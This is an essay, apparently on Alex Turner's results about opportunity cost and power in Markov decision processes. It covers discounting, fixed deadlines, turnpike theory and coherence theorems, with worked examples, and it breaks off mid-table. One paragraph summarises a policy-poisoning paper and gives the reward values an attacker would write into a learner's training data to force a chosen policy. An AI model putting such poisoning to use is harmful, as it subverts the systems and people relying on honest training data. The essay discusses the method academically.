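Both the inclusion test and the argument from opposite goals allow any utility function, even very strange ones. Suppose an agent can take 10 dollars or 5 dollars. The outcome sets are {10} and {5}, and neither contains the other, so the choice has a two-way cost under the inclusion test. The goal that favours 5 is to have as little money as possible. If we consider only goals for which more money is better, taking 10 has no opportunity cost, and the choice is a one-way difference.

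Restricting the goals in this way doesn't remove every two-way cost. Suppose the agent can have 10 dollars for certain or toss a fair coin for 25 dollars or nothing. More money is still better under every goal, but the agent's attitude to risk can differ from one goal to another. If utility is equal to the amount of money, the coin toss is better, with an expected utility of 12.5 against 10. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 10 dollars is better, with about 3.16 against 2.5. Choosing either option therefore has an opportunity cost under some goal.

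One lottery is at least as good as another for every goal that ranks more money higher exactly when, for every amount, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more. A coin toss for 5 or 10 dollars passes this test against a certain 5 dollars. A coin toss for 25 dollars or nothing fails it against a certain 10 dollars, because it gives a lower chance of winning at least 10. Two-way costs also return when money isn't the only thing at stake. People who all want more money can still disagree about whether a job with higher pay is better than one with shorter hours.

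A claim that a choice has an opportunity cost is incomplete until we say which goals it covers. Turner includes every reward function on states, and therefore the opposite of every goal. Someone could reasonably object that a loss for an agent that hates money isn't much of a loss. The objection has less force in the three-state world, where two ordinary goals, wanting to be at P and wanting to be at G, are enough to produce the two-way cost.

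### The cost of a step and the cost of a plan

The opportunity cost also depends on whether we consider one action or everything the agent goes on to do. Suppose someone stays in to read on Monday instead of seeing a film that is showing all week. That choice alone delays the film by a day, but if they read every evening that week, they miss it.

**The cost of a step, for a given goal, is the ability to reach that goal that the agent loses by taking one action, if it then does its best for the goal.** For a move from state s to state s′ and a reward function R, it is

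V\*(s, R) − [R(s) + γ · V\*(s′, R)].

The expression in brackets is the most the agent can collect if it starts with this move.

The cost of a plan, for a given goal R, is the reward the agent loses by following one policy throughout instead of the best one. If the policy collects a total discounted reward of V(s, R) from state s, and the best policy collects V\*(s, R), the cost is V\*(s, R) − V(s, R).

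Neither cost can be negative, because no action or policy can achieve more than the optimal value. For an agent at C, with γ = 0.9 and reward 1 at P, the optimal value is 9. If the agent steps to G, it can then collect at most 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the cost of the step is 1.71. (This is the earlier loss of 1.9, discounted by one step because we are measuring it from C.) If the agent goes to G and stays there, it collects no reward for this goal, so the cost of the plan is the full 9.

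The cost of a plan is the discounted sum of the costs of its steps. Once the agent is at G, each further step it stays there has a cost of 8.1 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0.81 for the goal P. The first of these steps has weight 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on, and the weights add up to 9. The total cost of staying is therefore 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, and adding the 1.71 for the step from C gives 9. The sum works for any plan because the optimal value of each later state appears in it once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. These values cancel, leaving the optimal value at the start minus the discounted rewards the agent collects.

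If two complete plans have different visit distributions, each is better than the other for some goal, so an agent that has to commit to one faces a two-way cost. A single step usually leaves many plans available, so one-way differences between steps are possible if the class of goals allows them. Taking the open ticket has no opportunity cost for any goal, but then boarding the morning train has one for the goal of travelling in the evening. The open ticket lets the traveller put off that cost until the morning train leaves.

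## Why discounting makes every real choice costly for some goal

When the goals are discounted rewards on states, every choice between two different next states has a two-way opportunity cost, so one-way differences between steps disappear. A slightly stronger version of Turner's theorem would give this result.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every action has a certain result, that a goal can be any reward function on states, and that γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The strengthened version is:

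**Some state offers a choice with a two-way opportunity cost if and only if some state has more than one possible future.**

Turner's own version uses the weaker formal definition, which requires only that two next states differ in value for at least one goal.

The "only if" half is easy. If every state has a single future, the agent never has two next states to compare.

For the other half, suppose some state has two futures. Just before they first differ, the agent is in the same state in both and can move to either of two different states, s₁ and s₂. This fork may come after the starting state. For example, an agent in a corridor that leads to C has several futures but no choice to make until it reaches C, so the cost arises at C. We still have to show that every fork has a two-way cost.

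### Arriving later

Take the goal of being in s₁, which gives a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. An agent at s₁ collects 1 immediately, plus something for any later visits, so the optimal value at s₁ is at least 1. An agent at s₂ collects nothing until it reaches s₁. If the shortest route takes d steps, the agent can do no better than take that route and then continue as if it had started at s₁. So

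V\*(s₂) = γ^d · V\*(s₁).

Since d is at least 1 and γ is less than 1, this is smaller than V\*(s₁). If there is no route from s₂ to s₁, V\*(s₂) is 0, which is also smaller. Moving to s₁ is therefore better for this goal. By the same argument, moving to s₂ is better for the goal of being in s₂, so the choice has a two-way cost.

In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, the goal P has value 10 at P and 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 at G, while the goal G has value 8.1 at P and 10 at G. The argument also applies to an agent at P, which can stay or step to C. Staying is better for the goal P (10 versus 9), but stepping to C is better for the goal C (5.26 versus 4.74), so staying also has an opportunity cost.

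Turner uses the factor γ^d in a similar way to show that every state has at least one visit distribution that no other state has. An agent that starts at s and returns as often as it can spends more discounted time at s than any agent that starts elsewhere, because those agents take time to reach s.

The proof relies on discounting because arriving d steps late multiplies the value by γ^d, which is less than 1 only because γ is. The case where γ approaches 1 needs separate treatment. The proof also holds at particular discount factors where two different plans tie. In the earlier example with S, X and Y, two plans gave the same visits at γ ≈ 0.618. But an agent that wants to be at X has better plans than these, and its optimal value is 1.618 at X and 1 at Y.

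### A goal for any set of values

The first proof requires actions with certain results, because otherwise the agent can't be sure of arriving in exactly d steps. A second proof also works when actions have random results. It starts with the desired state values and works backwards to a goal that produces them.

Let v be any list of numbers, one for each state, and define a reward function by

R(s) = v(s) − γ · (the highest expected v that the agent can get on its next step from s).

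Moving the last term to the other side gives

v(s) = R(s) + γ · (the highest expected v that the agent can get on its next step from s).

This is the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted value of the best next step. The optimal values for R must satisfy this equation, and v satisfies it by construction. So v is the optimal value function for R if the equation has only one solution.

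Only one list of values can satisfy the equation. Suppose two lists both do, and let D be the largest gap between them at any state. Whatever the agent does next, the expected values under the two lists differ by at most D, so the best expected values also differ by at most D. The equation multiplies this difference by γ, so D can be no larger than γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be 0. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the same fact as a method of calculation. The method starts with any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation, and the results converge to the optimal value function.

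Let p(s) and q(s) be the probabilities that two actions, taken in the same state, lead to state s. If these probabilities differ for at least one s, setting v(s) = p(s) − q(s) makes the expected v higher under the first action by Σ (p(s) − q(s))², which is positive. Setting v(s) = q(s) − p(s) makes the second action better by the same amount. Each list of values belongs to some goal, so each action is better than the other for some goal, and the choice has a two-way cost.

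Like the earlier argument, this one pairs a goal with its opposite, but it reverses the optimal values instead of the rewards and then finds a new reward function to match. The earlier argument failed when the agent had further choices to make, because reversing the rewards doesn't reverse the optimal values.

The three-state world shows the difference. Let v be 1 at P and 0 at C and G, with γ = 0.9. The formula gives:

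- R(P) = 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1
- R(C) = 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9
- R(G) = 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.

An agent at P can stay and collect 0.1 × 10 = 1. An agent at C loses 0.9 immediately and gains 0.9 × 1 by going to P, for a total of 0. An agent at G gets 0 whether it stays or crosses to P, so all three states have the values we wanted.

If we reverse the signs of the values, v is −1 at P and 0 elsewhere. The formula then gives a reward of −1 at P and 0 at C and G, because an agent at P can leave after one step. Changing the signs of the first reward function would give a different result.

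In the icy road example, results are random, and an agent that sets out for G ends up at P one time in five. If v is 1 at P and −1 at G, going to P for certain has an expected v of 1, while setting out for G has an expected v of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the values are reversed, going to P has an expected v of −1 and setting out for G has 0.6. The choice therefore has a two-way cost, even though both actions can lead to P.

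*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) includes a closely related result for rewards on state-action pairs. An attacker alters the rewards in a learner's training data so that the learner adopts the policy the attacker wants. Every possible table of optimal state-action values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the attacker can always find suitable rewards. For example, the attacker can make the chosen action better than the others by ε in every state by giving it a reward of (1−γ)ε and every other action a reward of −γε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9, the same numbers as at P and C above.

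### When every place is one step away

Turner argues that there is opportunity cost even in a complete graph, where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, because an agent that goes to one state on the next step can't be in a different state on that step. Turner was replying to a reader of the original post who had suggested the complete graph as a world without opportunity cost.

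Both proofs support Turner. If the agent can stay where it is as well as move, a goal that rewards one place has value 10 there and 9 everywhere else, and two places are enough for a choice. If the agent has to move on every step, a choice requires at least three places, because with two the agent can only go to the other one.

The cost in a complete graph is small, however. When the agent can stay or go anywhere, every place offers the same next steps, so the values of two places differ only by the reward for being there now:

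V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₂) = R(s₁) − R(s₂).

After one step, an agent that went to the wrong place has the same options as one that went to the right place. If we leave out the reward for the present state, as Turner does when measuring power, the agent can pursue any given goal equally well from every state. So the reader's suggestion is correct if opportunity cost means a lasting loss of ability. Turner's definition of opportunity cost also counts the loss during the step itself, and the theorem depends on that.

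### How many goals are affected

Two goals are enough to establish a two-way cost, even if those goals are rare exceptions. Turner proved that almost every goal gives two different states different optimal values, meaning that if the rewards come at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that the two values are equal is zero.

Under any one policy, an agent that starts in one state has a different visit distribution from an agent that starts in the other, so the two starting states have equal value only if the rewards satisfy one particular linear equation. The solutions form a flat surface with no volume in the space of all reward functions. A finite environment has finitely many policies of the kind Turner considers, so there are finitely many such surfaces, and together they still have no volume.

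In the three-state world, P and G have the same value only when they have the same reward, whatever the reward at C. Suppose P has the higher reward. An agent at P can copy an agent at G by staying as long as the other stays and leaving for C when the other leaves. It earns more until they reach C, and from there they have the same options, so P is worth more than G.

The result requires a continuous distribution. If a separate coin toss sets each state's reward to 0 or 1, P and G have the same reward half the time. Turner's example is a flat reward function, which gives every state the same reward and therefore the same value.

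A goal can change somewhat before the cost disappears. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how an agent's best policy responds to changes in its rewards. It uses the standard result that optimal values change by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest change in any reward, a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9. For the goal P, the values at P and G differ by 1.9. If every reward changes by less than 0.095, each value changes by less than 0.95, so P is still worth more. This limit is stricter than necessary here. P has a reward of 1 and G has 0, so P stays ahead as long as every reward changes by less than 0.5.

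### How large the loss can be

Almost every goal distinguishes between two states, but the difference may be too small to matter. To measure its size, we need to fix the scale of the rewards, so suppose they all lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, optimal values then lie between 0 and 10.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give an upper limit for states that the agent can travel between. If it can be sure of getting from each state to the other, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps, the values differ by at most

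(1−γ^k)/(1−γ).

The proof uses the fact that an agent in the worse state can always travel to the better one. At worst it earns nothing on the way, so it loses at most k steps' worth of discounted reward.

For P and G, k is 2 and the limit is 1.9, which is exactly the loss for the goal P. The limit is 1 for states one step apart, 5.2 for a trip of 7 steps, and 9.0 for a trip of 22 steps. So even a reversible step can make an agent lose most of what it could have achieved, if the way back is long enough. When there is no way back, the loss can be the full 10.

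The second proof also gives a lower limit on how large the gap in value between two states can be. Let v be 1 at s₁ and 0 everywhere else. The rewards from the formula then lie between −γ and 1. Adding γ to each and dividing by 1+γ brings them into the range from 0 to 1. The addition raises all the values equally, so only the division changes the gap, which becomes 1/(1+γ). This is 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and always more than a half. So if the agent can choose with certainty which of two states it reaches, each is better than the other for some goal by more than half of the largest reward it could earn in a single step.

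The same number appears in Turner's comparison of visit distributions. If an agent follows one policy from two different starting states, turning one visit distribution into the other requires moving a total of at least 1/(1+γ) units of discounted time between states. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.53 units out of the 10 in each distribution.

With random results, the loss can be as small as we like. Suppose the road gets so icy that an agent setting out for G ends up at P 99 times in 100. Setting out for G and going to P then lead to different places only 1% of the time. The values of P and G differ by at most 10, so the expected values after the two actions differ by at most 0.1. The choice still has a two-way cost, but few people would worry about it.

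These limits describe the goals that lose most. For a more typical figure, Turner's dissertation defines the *attainable utility distance* between two states as the average of

|V\*(s₁, R) − V\*(s₂, R)|

over reward functions R drawn from some continuous distribution. It has the usual properties of a distance. It is the same in both directions, it is zero only between a state and itself, and going through a third state is never shorter. If two states can reach each other in one step, the distance between them is less than 1, which makes it a natural basis for penalising an AI agent's large effects without discouraging ordinary movement.

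Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. At γ = 0.9, P and C are about 0.33 apart, and P and G are about 0.55 apart. The average loss between P and G is therefore less than a third of the largest possible loss.

The distance doesn't depend on which option is better for each goal, so it doesn't distinguish a two-way cost from a one-way difference. The train tickets illustrate this if holding each ticket is a state and each train is a state where the traveller stays after boarding. In the table, an option's average lead is the average amount by which it is better, counting zero for every goal where the other option is better. The two leads add up to the distance, apart from rounding.

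| Options (γ = 0.9) | Average lead of the first | Average lead of the second | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two places in a complete graph, with staying allowed | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| P or G | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Open or restricted ticket | 1.59 | 0.09 | 1.68 |

The tickets are three times as far apart as P and G, but nearly all of that distance comes from the open ticket's advantage. A large distance means a choice matters for many goals, but the agent may be able to avoid most of the loss by taking the better option.

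### Which assumptions matter

Several of the theorem's assumptions are easy to relax. The second proof allows random results. The first proof works with infinitely many states, because a shortest route still has a finite number of steps. Turner considers only stationary policies, but letting the agent vary its action each time it returns to a state wouldn't change the optimal values, because with discounting some stationary policy is always optimal.

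The discount factor matters more. At γ = 0, the agent ignores everything after the present moment, so no action has an opportunity cost. At γ = 1, the first proof fails whenever the agent can get from each state to the other, because arriving late no longer reduces the value. The second proof also fails, because adding the same number to every entry in v no longer changes R, so the same goal fits many different lists of values.

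Attaching rewards to state-action pairs would make the theorem broader but less interesting, because even in a choice between walking and running to G, each option would have an opportunity cost under some reward function. With rewards on states, that cost has to come from where the agent ends up.

The most questionable assumption is that a goal can be any reward function on states. With the random rewards used in the table, about 27% of goals favour the restricted ticket, and all of them reward holding it more than holding the open one. If goals can reward only the trains, the restricted ticket is never better, but the open ticket is still better for some goals.

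One reason to include such a wide range of goals is that we often don't know what an agent will want, so excluding any in advance means guessing. This is a good reason to include unusual destinations, but a weaker one to include a preference for one ticket over another, which enters the model only because the modeller gave each ticket its own state.

Many choices have a two-way cost even without such goals. In the three-state world, P is worth more than G exactly when P has the higher reward. So the choice between them has a two-way cost for any class of goals in which some reward P more than G and others reward G more than P. If the class contained only the goals P and C, stepping to P would never be worse than stepping to G.

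The first proof suggests a test for larger worlds. Suppose x and y are two places that someone might reasonably want to reach, and that s₁ is fewer steps from x than s₂ is, while s₂ is fewer steps from y. Then s₁ is better for the goal of being at x and s₂ for the goal of being at y, so choosing between them has a two-way cost. The choice between the restricted ticket and the open ticket fails this test because the restricted ticket brings the traveller no closer to either train than the open ticket does. The choice between starting a book and leaving for the cinema passes, because reading brings someone closer to finishing the book and leaving brings them closer to seeing the film.

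## What a fixed deadline changes

With discounted rewards, every fork has a two-way opportunity cost. With a known deadline and no discounting, some forks have no opportunity cost, even when very different futures are still possible. Which forks these are depends on the type of goal. A *final-state goal* depends only on where the agent is at the deadline. A *running-total goal* adds up the rewards for every state the agent visits.

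### Goals about the final state

The agent starts again at C in the three-state world. From there it has to move to P or G. It can stay at either, and it can cross between them only through C. The table lists where it can finish after each first move.

| Moves in total | Possible final states if it goes to P first | Possible final states if it goes to G first | Cost of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
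| 1 | P | G | Two-way |
| 2 | P, C | G, C | Two-way |
| 3 or more | P, C, G | P, C, G | None |

With two moves, going to P first rules out finishing at G, and going to G first rules out finishing at P. Neither set of final states contains the other, so by the inclusion test the cost is two-way. With three moves, an agent that goes to P first can finish at P by staying there, at C by staying once and then stepping to C, or at G by going back through C. Going to G first allows the same three final states, so an agent whose goal depends only on the final state has no reason to prefer either first move.

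The agent has only postponed the cost. Suppose it went to P and has two moves left. Staying lets it finish at P or C, while stepping to C lets it finish at P or G. Staying gives up G and stepping gives up C, so this choice has a two-way cost. With a hundred moves, the first 98 have no cost and each of the last two has a two-way cost, wherever the agent is.

How long the free period lasts depends on how quickly the agent can move around the graph. In a complete graph where the agent can also stay put, only the last move has a cost. At the other extreme, if the agent can't leave P or G once it arrives, the first move from C has a two-way cost no matter how distant the deadline is.

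With a deadline, it is also possible again for one step to be better than another for some goals and worse for none. Suppose the agent can leave P but not G, and has three moves. Going to P first leaves all three final states open, while going to G first leaves only G. Going to G first is never better for a goal that depends only on the final state, because an agent that wants to finish at G can get there on the last move. With discounted rewards, the same agent would have a reason to go to G first, since it would start collecting rewards there sooner.

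### Goals that add up every visit

Now suppose the agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for each visit to P. If it goes to G first instead of P, it loses the following amounts.

| Moves in total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if only the final state counts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss if every visit counts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The loss in the second row stops growing at 2 because the detour back through C takes two moves, however long the agent then stays at P. With later deadlines, the loss stays at 2 but becomes a smaller share of the total, which matters for goals about long-run averages.

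Adding up rewards over a fixed number of visits can also remove a choice's opportunity cost. Suppose an agent can go to A or to B, and that A and B lead only to each other. With two visits left, it can go to A then B or B then A. Both routes earn R(A) + R(B), so they tie for every reward function on states. With three visits left, A, B, A earns 2R(A) + R(B), while B, A, B earns R(A) + 2R(B), so the agent should start at whichever state has the higher reward. The routes tie again with four visits left, but not with five.

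With discounting, the answer lies in between. If we treat γ as the probability that the process continues after each visit, the number of visits is odd with probability 1/(1+γ). The expected difference in total reward between starting at A and starting at B is therefore (R(A) − R(B))/(1+γ), or about 0.53 times the difference in rewards at γ = 0.9. This equals the difference between the two discounted totals.

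These ties can't happen when the agent can stay in both of the states it is choosing between. With k visits left, an agent that wants to be at s₁ collects k by going there and staying, but at most k − 1 by going to s₂ first. The same is true with s₁ and s₂ swapped, so the choice has a two-way cost at every deadline.

### When the agent doesn't know the deadline

Final-state goals and discounted goals look very different, but the lottery turns one into the other. The process ends at step t with probability (1−γ)γ^t. If the agent cares only about the state it is in at that moment, the expected value of a plan is

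(1−γ) · [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …].

This is the discounted total, apart from the constant factor 1−γ. A discounting agent therefore ranks plans exactly as it would if it cared only about its final state and didn't know when the end would come.

This is why every fork has an opportunity cost under discounting, but few do under a known deadline. An agent that knows it has a hundred moves can go to G first and still finish at P. If each move might be its last, going to G first risks ending there instead of at P.

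Knowing the deadline also makes it worth counting steps, as in the earlier example of the three loops. Chatterjee and Doyen consider an agent that knows only the average stopping time, while an adversary chooses the probability of stopping at each step. They prove that some stationary plan is then optimal, so the agent gains nothing by counting.

### The last decision

With a deadline, many decisions can have no opportunity cost, but if the agent has a real choice, at least one decision must have one. A *result* is whatever the goals depend on at the end, which might be the final state, the number of visits to each state, or the full course of events. A goal can assign any number to each result. For now, we assume that every action has only one possible outcome.

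**If the agent has finitely many decisions and can bring about more than one result, at least one decision has a two-way opportunity cost.**

The proof uses a decision tree, which branches at every choice and ends in results. *Rational choice*, a philosophical essay on means and ends, defines such trees by levels. A result has level 0, and a decision is one level above the highest of its options. Because the tree is finite, every decision has a finite level.

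Take a decision with the lowest level among those from which more than one result is still possible. Each of its options has a lower level, so each leads to exactly one result, whatever the agent does later. At least two options lead to different results, x and y, because otherwise only one result would be possible. The decision therefore has a two-way cost by the inclusion test.

*Rational choice* has an example with two restaurants. One serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and the other serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. Choosing either restaurant has an opportunity cost even before the diner orders, because the first rules out the salad and the second rules out the egg sandwich. If both restaurants served all four dishes, a diner who cared only about the food would give up nothing by choosing one restaurant over the other, and would face an opportunity cost only when choosing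 a dish.

The agent might never reach the decision that the proof identifies. A traveller who takes the restricted train ticket has only the morning train left and makes no further choice, but has given up the evening train for nothing. An agent that refuses such losses can't avoid a two-way cost. If no two options at a decision have a two-way cost, one option keeps open every result that the others do, and the agent can take it without giving anything up. But the agent starts with several possible results and ends with one, so at some point it must face a decision where no option keeps everything open.

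Keeping options open is harmless only if the agent will use them well. *Rational choice* describes a party guest who wants exactly one glass of wine but always accepts a second after drinking the first. The guest would rather be limited to one glass than free to choose, even though the limit makes no new result possible. Optimal value leaves out this problem because it assumes the agent will choose the best action for the goal at every later step.

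### When actions have uncertain results

The argument also works with chance if we replace results with lotteries over results. Hammond (2026) discusses trees of this kind in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. Some branch has a last decision from which the agent can still bring about more than one lottery. From any later decision, the agent can bring about only one, so each option at this last decision leads to a single lottery, even if chance events come in between. Two of these lotteries differ. If their probabilities are p and q, the goal u = p − q favours the first and the opposite goal favours the second, as before.

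Chance can also stop an early move from being free. Suppose the agent on the icy road has three moves and wants to finish at G. If it goes to P first, it has time for one attempt to get from C to G, and an 80% chance of success. If it sets out for G at once, it has time for another attempt if it fails, and its chance is 96%. With five moves the gap falls from 16 percentage points to 3.2, and with seven to 0.64. So an early move that would be free on a dry road has a small cost on an icy one, because arriving early leaves time to recover from bad luck. (With three moves the cost is only one-way, since no final-state goal favours going to P first.)

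### Why the argument needs an end

Without a deadline, an agent may never face a last decision. Suppose it moves around the three-state world forever and its goal depends only on where it eventually settles. After any number of moves it can still settle at P or at G, so no move has an opportunity cost. But if it keeps crossing between them forever, it never settles at either and fails at both goals.

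That seems to contradict the earlier result that the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its steps. The explanation is that the sum leaves something over when we stop it early. With undiscounted running totals, after any number of steps,

starting ability = reward collected so far + costs of the steps so far + ability remaining.

At a deadline, the remaining ability is zero, so a plan that collects less than the best one must have lost the difference at particular steps. Discounting multiplies the remaining ability by γ^t, which shrinks it towards zero. Without a deadline or discounting, the agent can keep its ability forever and never use it.

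Sometimes a decision is the last one only in the model. Hammond discusses trees that a decision-maker has cut short because the full problem is too large to analyse. A chess program, for instance, can't follow most lines of play to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and estimates the value of each position it has reached. In such a tree, the last-decision argument applies to the positions at the cut. If the estimates treat two positions as equivalent for every goal, choosing between them appears to have no opportunity cost, although it might turn out to have one later in the game.

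### Different destinations, the same road

Agents with different final goals can often begin in the same way when the deadline is far off. Economists call a version of this the *turnpike* property, after an American word for a toll road. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name in 1958, in a passage that *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes at length. For a short trip, the best route may use only minor roads. For a long one, it is better to join the turnpike, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end". Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow were describing an economy that must build up a particular mix of capital by a given date. Whatever the mix, the economy should spend most of the time growing in the proportions that let it grow fastest, and adjust near the end.

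The three-state world has a turnpike if we combine both kinds of goal. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every visit to P, plus a bonus that depends on its final state. With three or more moves, an agent at C should go to P first, whatever the bonuses are, and stay there until two moves remain. If the only bonus is at G and is worth more than 2, the agent should use those two moves to reach G. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) describes the general pattern for Markov decision processes. If each state has a unique best long-run action and the horizon is long enough, the agent should take that action, whatever the final reward, until some number of steps from the end.

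Growth models have a smoother version. Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, gives an example in which a company turns an investment of x into 5x^0.34 each period. The owner reinvests part of this and spends the rest, aiming to maximise the undiscounted sum of satisfaction, which in each period is the logarithm of the amount spent. If the owner had to hold the investment at one level forever, the best level would be about 2.23, which maximises 5x^0.34 − x. Grüne calculates the best plans for horizons from 5 to 19 periods. In all of them, investment stays close to this level most of the time, and a longer horizon adds only time near it. The owner runs the investment down to nothing at the end because money left in the company after the last period is worth nothing.

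Grüne doesn't require the owner to leave anything behind. If we add such a requirement, we can see how far back its influence reaches. The table shows the best investment levels over ten periods, starting from 1, for an owner who can finish with nothing and for one who has to finish with 4. (It ignores a small minimum investment in Grüne's model.)

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
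|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish with 0 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.04 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.17 | 2.04 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Finish with 4 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.04 | 2.17 | 2.21 | 2.24 | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.95 | 4.00 |

Both owners begin by reinvesting almost exactly 34% of what the company returns, and their plans differ by less than 1% up to period 5. In the last period, one reinvests nothing and the other reinvests about 55%. The plans start out so similar because the departure from 34% in each period is only about a third as large as in the next. Either owner could make the other's first investment and lose almost nothing.

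### When the turnpike property holds

McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proves results of this kind by the "value loss" method. Here an agent loses at least some minimum amount in each period it spends well away from the turnpike, compared with a period on it. If the agent can reach the turnpike with a limited loss, staying away for long can't be worthwhile, because the accumulated losses would eventually exceed the loss from getting there. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, give a modern version of the argument with the same two requirements. If the agent also has to finish in a particular state, it must be able to get there from the turnpike with a limited loss.

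Trélat and Zuazua prove a sharper result for linear systems in which the agent can steer from any state to any other, and pays a quadratic penalty for departing from a preferred state and a preferred level of control. The distance between the best path and the turnpike at time t is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)),

where T is the deadline and ν is a positive number that doesn't depend on T or on the required start and end. The first term measures the lingering influence of the start and the second measures the influence of the end. Both are tiny in the middle of a long horizon.

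The property can fail if two places are equally good to stay in. Suppose the agent in the three-state world earns 1 for each visit to P or G, and gets a bonus for finishing at one of them. It should go straight to the place with the bonus and stay there, because crossing over later would waste a move at C. The bonus therefore determines the first move, no matter how distant the deadline is.

The turnpike also helps only agents that want similar things along the way. Both owners in the table enjoy spending and differ only in what they want at the end. An owner who wanted the investment to be as large as possible in every period would reinvest everything from the start. So turnpike results show that early steps can have almost no opportunity cost for goals that share their running rewards, which is a much narrower class than all reward functions.

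### What final-state goals rule out

If an early move has no opportunity cost, we learn nothing from it about which final state the agent wants. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) ask the related question of which policies could be optimal for some goal about the final state. They assume that each action's result is certain, that the agent gets no reward before the end, and that a policy can depend on the time as well as the state. They exclude the goal under which all final states are equally good, because every policy is optimal for it.

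Some policies are optimal only if all states are equally good. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of always staying put in a world where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. An agent that starts at A and stays there could have finished anywhere, so for the policy to be optimal, A must be at least as good as every other state. An agent that starts at B also stays there, so B must be at least as good as A. The same reasoning applies to every state, so all of them must be equally good.

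The general theorem extends this reasoning. Suppose a policy leads to the final state x from one position and to y from another, although the agent could have reached both from either position. Any goal for which the policy is optimal must then value x and y equally. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for the trivial goal. Otherwise, it is optimal for some nontrivial goal. In the three-state world, for instance, a policy of staying put at both P and G is optimal for a goal that values P and G equally and C less.

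This constraint applies to where the agent finishes and leaves it a lot of freedom on the way. In the world where every place is one step away, an agent that wanders for 99 moves and goes to P on the hundredth still does as well as possible at the goal of finishing at P. If it earned a point for every visit to P, it could miss out on 99 points by wandering this way. A final-state goal restricts an early move only when that move affects which final states the agent can still reach.

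Wentworth and Lorell point out that their theorem would rule out no policy if goals could reward earlier steps in any way. We could then make any policy optimal by rewarding the agent for doing whatever it prescribes, but those rewards would have to depend on actions. If rewards depend only on states, staying put everywhere is still optimal only when all states are equally good, because otherwise an agent in a worse state would gain by moving to a better one. The result therefore depends on both what a goal can reward and when.

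In the discussion under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader objected that the theorem assumes that the agent has utilities over outcomes, which coherence theorems usually set out to prove. Wentworth replied that we can describe any system as maximising some utility function, but that the function is usually short-sighted and concerned with things close to the system. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to fit a utility function over distant things, which is a much stronger requirement. The reader answered that, with enough freedom in how we describe outcomes, we could describe even a short-sighted system as pursuing a distant goal.

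The reader's point also applies to opportunity cost. The first move from C has no opportunity cost when the deadline allows three or more moves. But if the final state includes a complete record of how the agent got there, that move has a two-way opportunity cost at every deadline.

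## How farsightedness changes the cost

When the deadline is distant, an early move can have no opportunity cost because the agent has time to undo it. Patience might also remove the opportunity cost for a discounting agent, depending on how we measure that cost and whether the agent can return to its earlier state.

In the three-state world with goal P, an agent at P has an optimal value of 1/(1−γ). An agent at G takes two steps to reach P, so its optimal value is γ²/(1−γ). The loss from being at G instead of P is therefore 1 + γ, which tends to 2 as γ approaches 1, or one point for each step of delay. The loss as a share of the value at P is 1 − γ², which tends to 0 because the value at P grows without limit.

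To compare agents with different discount factors, we can multiply every value by 1−γ. The weights on all the steps then add up to 1, so a scaled value is a weighted average of the reward per step. From C, the scaled value for the goal P is γ if the agent goes straight there and γ³ if it goes to G first. The scaled cost of stepping to G is therefore γ − γ³. If the agent can't return from G, it gets nothing for this goal, so the scaled cost is γ.

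| Discount factor γ | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from being at G instead of P (1 + γ) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| The same loss as a share of the value at P (1 − γ²) | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Scaled cost of stepping from C to G (γ − γ³) | 0.10 | 0.385 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Scaled cost if G has no way back (γ) | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The third row rises to a peak near γ = 0.58 and then falls. On the lottery reading of discounting, γ − γ³ is the probability that the process ends one or two steps after the agent leaves C, which are the only times the detour through G leaves it in the wrong place. This probability is small at γ = 0.1, because the process usually ends while the agent is still at C, and small at γ = 0.99, because the process usually lasts long enough for the delay not to matter.

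In the last row, an agent that steps into a G with no exit loses 100% of what it could have earned for P, whatever its discount factor. The scaled cost rises with γ only because a more patient agent puts more of the total weight on what comes after the choice.

### The length of the way back

Arriving d steps late multiplies the value by γ^d, so an agent d steps from the place it wants to be loses a share 1 − γ^d of that value. The table gives this share for several distances.

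| Steps needed to get there | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
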